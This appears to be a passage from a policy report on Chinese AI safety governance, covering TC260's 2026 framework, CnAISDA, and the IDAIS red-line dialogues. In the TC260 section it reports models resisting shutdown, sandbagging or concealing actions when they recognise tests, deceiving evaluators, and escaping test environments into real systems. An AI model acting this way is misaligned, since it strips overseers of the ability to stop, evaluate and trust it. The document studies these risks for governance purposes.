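The 2026 edition rests on a judgement that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent, according to an official Chinese policy of that year in a translation by Sinocism, is a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. TC260 divides the dangers of agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone may steal an agent's credentials, or its operator may give it more access than the job needs.
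- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent may misunderstand its instructions, or an attacker may redirect it to another goal.
- **Use of tools.** An attacker may tamper with the software that the agent calls on, or with the answers it receives.
- **Memory.** False or poisoned records may lead to bad decisions, and stored data may leak.

The framework lists separate risks for embodied AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines. A sensor may misread a scene, or a faulty decision may injure someone. People may grow attached to a humanlike machine, or find that nobody is clearly responsible when it harms them. The list also covers groups of machines, such as drones or warehouse robots, where one failure can spread to the rest. Wen regarded the separate treatment of agents and embodied AI as a structural shift in governance, because actions in virtual space now have physical effects.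 The appendix on agents is also the longest, at nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles.

TC260 also added warnings about how models themselves may behave. Under inherent risks, it warns that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain access and resources without permission, and bypass protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its abilities and refuse users' instructions. An accompanying box describes three kinds of reported behaviour. Some models refused to stop when told to and interfered with the means of stopping them. Others recognised that they were being tested and lowered their performance or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems outside it.

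This differs considerably from the 2024 item on uncontrollable AI. TC260 now lists the warning signs among the faults of existing models instead of treating them as speculation about the future. It also gives a more ordinary cause, in which a model with no self-awareness or desire for power can resist shutdown because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. The box lists the practical consequences: safety limits fail, models evade human intervention, and tests no longer show reliably whether a system is safe. TC260 still places a lasting escape from human control in the derivative class.

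TC260 attributes the three behaviours to industry reports and names no model or developer, so readers cannot tell whether any of the cases involved Chinese models or whether a Chinese laboratory has reproduced them. The account of models breaking out of a test fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The passage shows that Chinese standards officials consider such reports relevant to their work, but it is not evidence that they can detect the same behaviour in a Chinese model.

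In their section on cybersecurity, the drafters warn that an agent with a legitimate goal may exceed its limits, form the intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack by itself, in severe cases causing a widespread incident without warning. In Framework 1.0, the risk was that human attackers would use AI to work faster. A defence based on finding malicious users would miss an agent whose user had asked for something harmless.

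In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI in a repeating cycle. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of development exceed what humans can foresee and control. In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cited this warning as one of the signs that Chinese policymakers have acknowledged the risks. But in the preface TC260 calls only for attention and vigilance, and the framework has no section or appendix on the subject.

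TC260 is also cautious about international action. In its general principles for 2026, it calls for active study of agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. The passage does not propose any norms, define a catastrophic risk, or name the parties who would have to agree. Chinese negotiators could still cite it as an official text if another government suggests such norms.

The principle on loss of control repeats the leadership's call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and its aim of keeping AI "always under human control". Xi used that last phrase at the World AI Conference two months before it entered the CAC's working guidance. TC260 still does not assign the monitoring to a particular agency in the principle.

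All of this is consistent with CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which found that policymakers in Beijing largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The Framework lists loss of control as a serious risk alongside others such as biased data and leaked personal information. This will seem strange to readers who think loss of control could end human civilisation, but for officials who have to divide work among ministries, it makes an unfamiliar danger look like other problems the state already manages.

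### Export controls as a safety risk

The Framework has complained about foreign technology restrictions since 2024. In its current wording, it accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development, and of maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain. It lists chips, software, tools and services as supplies at risk, with services added by TC260 after the first edition. It names no country but plainly refers above all to the United States, whose controls on advanced chips Chinese leaders have often criticised.

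TC260 places the complaint among the inherent risks, next to hardware faults and hidden weaknesses in software components. It defines that class as covering defects in the technology, so another government's trade policy does not fit. The classification makes sense only under the wider meaning of *anquan*. An interrupted chip supply can halt a Chinese service just as a technical failure can, and a ministry responsible for keeping the service running has to plan for both.

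Western officials could accept the Framework's passages on deceptive models almost unchanged, but they could not endorse its whole list of risks without agreeing that their own export controls make AI less safe. American officials defend those controls on security grounds, so a joint text would have to use only part of the list and leave out the supply-chain risks.

### Grading a risk: the example of a power company

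Risks are classified by source and graded to show how much effort each deserves. Since 2025 TC260 has recommended grading risks mainly by the setting in which an organisation uses the AI system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of use. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 wants regulators to adapt the method to their own industries. Ten days after publishing it, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

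The table gives the hypothetical example of a provincial power company that wants an AI agent to predict demand, read fault reports and switch circuits. The company would first look for risks in each class, then choose measures against them. The measures in the table come from the first two editions and from officials' descriptions of testing under the third.

| What could go wrong | Class | Technical measure | Management measure |
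|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a reading from a substation | Inherent | Make the reasoning behind its outputs easier to explain and check | Test it in-house, then have an outside body verify the result |
| An attacker takes over an agent that has too much access | Application | Restrict its functions to a preset scope; check outside tools for weaknesses | Keep operating logs; allow spot checks by the regulator |
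| The agent misreads an instruction and plans the wrong switching sequence | Application | Install a circuit breaker and a one-click stop | Leave the final decision on critical steps to a person |
| Engineers rely on the agent and forget how to run the network themselves | Derivative | Provide emergency controls that work without it | Warn staff against overuse |

The grade determines how strict these measures should be. Electricity supply is critical infrastructure, so the setting supports a high grade. The level of intelligence would depend largely on whether the agent acts on its own or only makes suggestions. An agent that switches circuits across a province could reasonably count as a major or extremely serious risk, because one error might cut power to hospitals and water pumps over a wide area. The same model drafting maintenance reports in a single office might be a low or moderate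 risk, since an engineer would read the reports before anyone acted on them.

The company and its regulator could still disagree about the grade. Sheehan and Singer described the grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and an energy regulator would have to decide how much weight to give each factor. For example, a trial in one substation is small in scale, but the setting is still critical. The agreed grade would matter more if the planned standard set fixed duties for each grade.

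Wen defended the flexibility of this approach, arguing that safety requirements should rise when developers discover greater risks and fall when the risks prove smaller, without a fixed balance between safety and innovation. The Framework also encourages regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can make and correct mistakes before general release. This flexible approach works well where trials can reveal errors while they are still small, but it is less suitable for irreversible harms because the evidence for stricter rules might come too late.

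### Missing thresholds, duties and evaluators

The first edition of TC260's framework came closest to setting a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra precautions. It proposed that developers register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", and that these systems be protected throughout their life. It didn't give a figure for the threshold or describe a test for finding it. The 2025 grading method uses three broad factors, two of which, setting and scale, concern how people use a system rather than what the model can do.

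This is a particular problem for frontier risk. A new model that only its developer's staff can use has few users and no public application, so it would score low on scale and perhaps on setting. Yet the behaviour that worries TC260 most in 2026, such as breaking out of an isolated environment, happened during tests, when a model may have no customers. A regulator could still give such a model a high grade based on its level of intelligence alone, and the Framework's guidelines also cover research and development before release. But a developer would need a more exact rule to know when an unreleased model had become too dangerous for further work without new safeguards.

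The Framework also does not require a company to suspend training or withhold a product. Its circuit breakers and one-click controls only stop a system that is already running. Because compliance is voluntary, a company that judged its own model an extremely serious risk could continue without breaching the Framework, though other laws might apply. TC260 could not impose a binding duty on its own authority. That would require a law, or a regulation from the CAC or another ministry, and a body with the power to enforce it.

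Any such duty would need an evaluator whose findings the regulator trusted. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网, quotes two experts from bodies that helped draft the current edition. One of them, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a layered system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check. Li also wanted testers to change the content and scope of their tests as the technology develops. The report does not identify a body that would test frontier models before release.

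Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical support centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had judged that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind American work and that the science of measuring such risks was immature everywhere.

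If a model recognises that it is being tested and conceals an ability from a company's assessment, an outside body that repeats the same assessment will probably miss the ability too. To have a better chance of finding it, the regulator's spot check would need different methods or access to the model's internal workings.

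## The Chinese scientists and advisers who warn of catastrophe

A small group of Chinese scientists and advisers had been warning at home and abroad about losing control of AI before the risk appeared in TC260's Framework or Xi Jinping's speeches. They argue that advanced AI may escape human control or help people do large-scale harm, and that no country can protect itself alone. The best known are the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. All of them work at universities or laboratories that the state runs or backs, and several advise the government.

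### Why they expect disaster

Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. At the World AI Conference that July, Yao said that humans had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come either from the nature of the machines or from malicious people using them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech at length.

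He has since become more specific. In June 2025 he warned that models, once intelligent enough, will deceive people, according to MIRI. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that a year later he listed three classes of risk: misuse, loss of control over a long horizon, and "cognitive erosion". He proposed open methods, shared standards and tests that other laboratories can repeat. His own team at Tsinghua University is building such tests.

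Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more concerned with an AI's motives. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had not given a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he said that such a system would see humans as humans see ants. On this view, an AI could destroy people simply because it was indifferent to them.

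Zeng's argument assumes that a superintelligence would have its own interests, which sceptics can reasonably doubt. But the danger does not depend entirely on that assumption, because a model may also resist shutdown just to finish a task, as TC260 warned in 2026.

Zhang, a former president of Baidu, has given most of his public support to joint warnings by scientists. He founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Yao and two Western colleagues. At the London meeting in April 2026, participants focused on misuse and warned that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded. The forecast does not depend on assumptions about what an AI might want, and it can be checked by spring 2027.

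### Safety as a global public good

Xue and Fu focus more on why governments fail to prevent a catastrophe than on how one would happen. In 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. Economists use the term for something that benefits every country, including those that did not contribute to it. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, and all of them end up with too little safety. A pathogen designed with AI, or a model that spreads from server to server, would cross borders, so a careless developer in one country could harm people in others.

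Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, applies the same idea to diplomacy. In a newspaper article in February 2025, she conceded that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tensions lasted, but she asked the leading AI powers to keep catastrophic risks separate from their other disputes. Her centre at Tsinghua had already been doing this for years. Its report *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) counts 14 private dialogues on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

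The public-good argument is strongest for harms that cross borders but weaker for the research that might prevent them. American policymakers worry that technical cooperation with China would improve its military or commercial AI, because much of the knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, a developer can use a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks to measure progress in building models that do so. Governments can therefore agree that safety benefits everyone and still refuse to share the methods.

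### Whether to build superintelligence at all

Zeng comes closest to the view that nobody should build superintelligence, at least for now. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he argued that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do it.

Zhou works on the assumption that developers will continue to advance AI. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself, and in 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. The name suggests a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where development should follow the diagonal. Yellow lines would serve as warnings and red lines as limits.

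In July 2025 Zhou also proposed a five-level scale for increasingly general AI, with safety standards for each level. A system at the fourth level would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields and would need to be able to reflect on its own evolution, according to Concordia AI's report from the World AI Conference.

The disagreement depends largely on whether safety can be measured. Zhou's law is useful only if engineers can measure safety well enough to know that it has kept up with capability. For current models, they can at least count failures in tests, though imperfectly. Zeng argues that no such evidence exists for superintelligence, so nobody could tell whether development was still on the diagonal.

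Xue is more welcoming of AI than Zeng. He describes it as a transformation that people must learn to embrace, and thinks companies should compete to offer better models with less risk to society. Yao predicted elimination only if people did nothing.

Their institutions divide along similar lines. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo found that Shanghai is building much of the infrastructure for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's group in Beijing decide which risks to test for and why. He considered this division of labour useful. It may also hide a disagreement, because an engineer who treats safety as part of development has less reason to ask whether that development should continue.

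Fu also disagrees with many Western colleagues about open models. The Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-source systems may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Her position is hard to reconcile with the fear that small groups could acquire dangerous abilities.

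### The panel with Senator Sanders

At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Xue and Zeng spoke alongside Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. All four considered uncontrollable AI plausible and thought current assessments might underestimate the risk, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). They compared managing the risk to nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

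Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together over AI as it had over nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that countries were trying, but their efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. The transcript, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), records three reasons: people may not see the risks coming, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the major AI countries apart.

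Xue described China's policy as acting quickly and correcting mistakes later. He said regulators should accept that a rule will have holes and should work with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse" with them. He also said they should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is a clear danger to the public. This exception fits poorly with his first reason for the lack of cooperation. If people cannot see a catastrophic risk in advance, the danger may not be clear until it is too late for a nudge to work.

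Xue rejected the idea that China and the United States are in an AI race, saying that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead. He proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from both countries would develop safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks together. He also wanted the two countries to work together to help developing countries, an aim Beijing promotes in its own diplomacy.

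Xue's institute called the meeting a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars. But Sanders had brought together people already known for such warnings, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many experts in either country share their concerns. Still, two Chinese scholars with official connections were willing to discuss human extinction in front of American politicians, and the institute was willing to publicise the discussion.

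### The launch and membership of CnAISDA

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue chaired the session. He called the association China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with institutes elsewhere, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

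The founders presented the association differently to English and Chinese readers. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and ends with the word for "network" instead of "association". In the English launch document, the association calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, it calls only for early warnings about such systems, and such warnings would not require agreed thresholds.

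Both versions propose that the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. For open-weight models, that would mean acting before release, a point Fu's defence of openness does not address.

CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
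- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute with which Yao is affiliated
- CAICT, the industrial ministry's think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the same ministry

CCID helps to run industry groups, including the semiconductor association, but unlike the others it had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might provide administrative support or represent the "development" in the association's name.

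Tsinghua is the centre of the network. The association has its address and telephone number at the university, where Yao, Xue and Fu are also based. The university's Institute for AI International Governance hosted the launch with the Qi Zhi Institute. Tsinghua was a natural choice because it has long had close ties with foreign universities and its professors advise senior officials. When DigiChina examined the association's website just before the launch, it found no director, only a list of ten experts without stated roles.

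The association's founders have always claimed government support, but for months no official confirmed it. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the state planning agency, the NDRC, publicly confirmed that the members had set it up with government backing. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had named the NDRC as a possible sponsor. Huo's remark makes this more likely, but it does not establish who supervises the association, or whether a foreign institute's agreement with it would count as an agreement with the Chinese state.

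### How it compares with the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States created new government organisations, whereas China put existing ones under a common name. The details of the British and American institutes below date from mid-2025.

| | CnAISDA | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Represent China abroad; advise the government | Test models, conduct research and work with foreign counterparts | Test models, conduct research and work with foreign counterparts |
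| Testing | None of its own, though some members test models | Tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, among others | Tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, among others |
| Staff and money | No dedicated staff or budget as of October 2025 | More than 100 full-time staff; about £50 million a year | Government staff and funding |
| Legal standing | Network with government support but no clear official status | Government organisation | Government office without power to license models |

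Like China, Canada, France and India have divided the work among a network of existing bodies. China's network spared the government from choosing among institutions that each wanted to lead. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* gave a less flattering explanation: Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on safety, and the government had not decided what it wanted. Both explanations may be true, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid choosing a lead institution.

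The larger difference is in capacity. The American office employs people to examine models, whereas in China the members do that work. The strongest member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a poor substitute for a public tester because it competes with the companies whose models it would examine. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand a rival's model before release.

### The rival institute in Beijing

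The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng directs, is not among the members. It opened in September 2024 and functions as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. It appears to test Chinese models, and its researchers have developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests covering AI agents, scientific research, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks.

Zeng had apparently hoped to lead something larger. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and in a United Nations speech that September he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. Other groups in Beijing and Shanghai were making their own bids. Zeng joined the national association as one of its experts, but his institute did not join, and nobody has publicly explained why. As a city's institute,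 it may have been left out to keep any one contender from claiming the national title, although the Tsinghua group gained the most from the final arrangement.

### How ideas from abroad reached Chinese policy

Singer and colleagues attribute CnAISDA's creation mainly to "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected experts who promote an idea within government and wait for a chance to use it. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. In 2023 several of them signed international warnings about extinction and uncontrolled AI, and that November the new British and American AI safety institutes gave them a model.

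In June 2024 Tegmark raised the subject at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. A month later the party's Third Plenum promised a system for overseeing AI safety. The plenum did not mention an institute, but a provincial official explaining the promise in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology", so the experts' proposal now fitted the party's wording.

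Good evidence supports this account. The same people took part in the foreign discussions and helped found the association, and the launch document assigns safety institutes the tasks that Britain had given its own institute: evaluation, research and standards. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used the British institute's testing software.

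Concern has also spread beyond the people who first raised it. Zheng Nanning, the academic who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that once AI controls its own training, it could exceed what people can predict or control. He had not previously spoken in public about frontier AI safety. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

The explanation can understate China's own contribution to what is better described as an exchange of ideas than an import. Fu led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019, and the expert committee under Xue asked for human control in 2021, two years before Bletchley. Chinese scientists also help to write the international documents they later cite at home. Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zhou sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety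 with contributors from several countries. The idea of a safety institute, however, clearly came from abroad, as did the diplomatic reason to have one.

### Why officials supported it

Singer and colleagues think that the experts sincerely fear catastrophe but that official backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". China had reason to feel left out, because it was not a member of an international network of safety institutes formed by other countries. When ten founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. Three months later China had an association designed to talk to such institutes.

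CnAISDA's design is the best evidence for this judgement. A government that mainly feared dangerous Chinese models would need people to test them, but CnAISDA opened in Paris with an English-only website and no employees of its own. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the plenum's promise had led many observers to expect a supervision system, but that China had so far created "more of an engagement platform". By then, CnAISDA had still done little of substance about global risks.

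CnAISDA put existential risk in its founding document, and the government allowed it to. This is harder to explain if China wanted only a seat, because it could have avoided the subject of catastrophe. France and India announced their counterparts in January 2025 without discussing loss of control. It may be only that experts wrote the document and officials saw no harm in it, but it suggests that the subject was acceptable to Beijing well before Xi spoke of loss of control in July 2026.

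Xi's speech makes the judgement of June 2025 less certain, though evidence from lower levels still supports it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society talked to people close to the regulators in July 2026 and concluded that the authorities still cared mainly about information security and content. He found that loss of control was mostly not a priority for laboratories either, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

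Officials' motives can also change once an institution exists. Officials who support a safety body for diplomatic reasons must send someone to its meetings and prepare answers to foreigners' questions, which gives the experts regular access to them. The experts appear to have understood this. That access does not necessarily change domestic rules, and a place in international talks gives the experts no power over Chinese companies.

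### What it has done since, and whether another body has replaced it

CnAISDA's first large event after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that AI could assist with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers also released an updated set of voluntary company commitments. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) reports that CnAISDA experts attended a meeting at Tsinghua in March 2026 with the Safe AI Forum, which helps organise the IDAIS meetings.

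On 18 July 2026 the association held a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The more than 70 participants included members of British, American, Singaporean, South Korean and other delegations, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards. The association also promised to advance research on evaluating frontier models, but its announcement mentioned no new staff, budget or testing programme. Its members continue to do such work under their own names. CAICT, for instance, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

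When China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that the new body was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Geopolitechs reasoned that the internet regulator would handle rules at home while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad, including at the United Nations.

So far this has not happened. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the organisation on 16 July 2026 and eight more soon joined, but in August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). CnAISDA held its evening discussion two days after the signing, and the announcement still described it as "representing China". That description comes from Tsinghua, which has an interest in the association's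 survival, but foreign delegations attended, which suggests that others still consider it worth talking to.

The World AI Cooperation Organization and CnAISDA do different work. The new organisation is mainly a means of bringing AI skills and infrastructure to developing countries. Because it belongs to dozens of governments, it cannot represent China alone when a British or Singaporean safety institute wants a Chinese counterpart. It has still drawn the political attention. Xi presented it as a milestone in his conference speech, and Triolo described CnAISDA as only one part of a growing network of Chinese safety bodies.

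## Expert dialogues hosted in Beijing and Shanghai

Since 2023, Chinese scientists and advisers have negotiated joint texts on AI risk with foreign colleagues, often at meetings in Beijing or Shanghai. The best-known series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), produced five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. The texts are not binding on governments or companies. Some of their ideas have since appeared in Chinese documents, mostly ones that the same people helped write.

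### How an unofficial dialogue works

The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the IDAIS meetings, usually with a local partner. In unofficial dialogues between experts from two countries, each side often has its own convenor. The organisers choose the guests, so they largely decide whose agreement the final text will record.

Guests may talk off the record, so nobody quotes them by name. A professor who advises a ministry can admit that a policy has a weak point, and a company scientist can describe a worrying test without speaking for an employer. The rule also hides disagreement, because readers of the published text see only the wording that the group could accept. If a demand is missing, they cannot tell whether one person refused it or nobody raised it.

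The organisers take the group's agreed texts to people with more power. Participants in the first Beijing meeting agreed on their statement on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice six months later, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined a group of policymakers to hear the scientists' proposals.

Experts who sign a dialogue statement commit only themselves. A chief executive who signs as an expert does not change company policy, and a former official cannot promise anything for a ministry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), from a meeting held in Beijing in October 2025, consists of recommendations to the two governments, despite the word "agreement" in its title. The participants hoped that such talks would lead to Track 1.5 and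 then Track 1 talks. On 6G mobile networks, they wanted to give official negotiators a "technical menu". Experts can save officials work by supplying options and wording.

### The five red lines of March 2024

The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. The 25 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the Chinese scientists and advisers Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying. Senior staff at Chinese AI companies also signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

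IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines the five lines as follows:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to duplicate itself or raise its own abilities unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
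- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

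The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, even if a system never uses them. Testers can therefore find a breach in a laboratory before anyone is harmed. Some of these abilities are useful, however. A model that can break into networks unaided may help network owners find weaknesses, but it would cross the line even if it were used only for that purpose.

The deception line covers only deception about the other four lines, which it is meant to protect, so a chatbot that lies about the weather would not cross it. If a model can fool its testers about its ability to build a better version of itself, a clean test result no longer shows that it has stayed within the line on replication.

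The signatories did not specify how to measure whether a system had crossed any of the lines, so two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether its help to a weapon designer was "substantial". They recognised this and asked for testing methods before there was a serious risk of a system crossing a line. Developers would have to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would stay within the lines.

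They proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would determine whether a country's rules met global standards, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. AI developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

According to IDAIS, the officials who heard the proposals on the second day "expressed enthusiasm". *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, was among the company heads. These accounts come from the organisers and don't identify the officials or the proposals they liked. They show that senior officials were willing to hear foreign scientists discuss human extinction four months before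 the Third Plenum promised to oversee AI safety, but they don't show that the discussion influenced the plenum.

### How the demands changed from Oxford to London

IDAIS held its first meeting near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The participants called in general terms for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. Participants at each later meeting made more specific demands, though they dropped some of the earlier ones.

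| Meeting | Main concern | What developers should do | International arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Not specified in detail | Coordinated action on research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Loss of control and misuse | Prove that systems will not cross red lines | Global standards, an audit and limits on market access |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophic risks that could arrive at any time | Submit a safety case for the most capable models | A body to bring national safety authorities together |
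| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and escape from human control | Accept compulsory evaluation and monitoring | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with a body to coordinate |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Test before release and delay it if necessary | Sharing of threat information between countries |

In Venice the scientists proposed a procedure for applying the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduces early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and a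 government could forbid further training until outside experts had approved the case.

After release, automatic checks would confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still held, and would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the case did not cover.

To address distrust between states, the Venice signatories also proposed global funds for verification, meaning methods that would let one government check another's safety claims without learning its secrets. Possible methods ranged from independent audits to mechanisms built into AI chips. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* brought the statement to a wider audience in Noema, a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which had helped host the meeting.

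The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Robert Trager of Oxford attended. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhou Bowen were among the Chinese participants. The meeting ended the day before Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in the same city.

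When they met in Beijing, the scientists had described deception as something to prevent, but in Shanghai they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, and gave examples. This did not quite mean that a model had crossed the red line on deception set in Beijing, which requires a model to mislead people consistently. But it weakened the case for relying on tests that a model may recognise and manipulate.

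The signatories made three policy recommendations. First, governments should require developers to conduct safety evaluations, have people attack their models to find flaws, and monitor advanced models before and after release. Second, countries should agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Third, researchers should learn to build systems that are safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. As in 2024, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

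The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, had a different focus from the earlier ones. The text published by Tsinghua AIR is mainly about terrorists, criminals and individuals who use AI to attack computer networks or design pathogens. Its signatories mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. They wrote that frontier systems could by then find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, so some damage was already likely.

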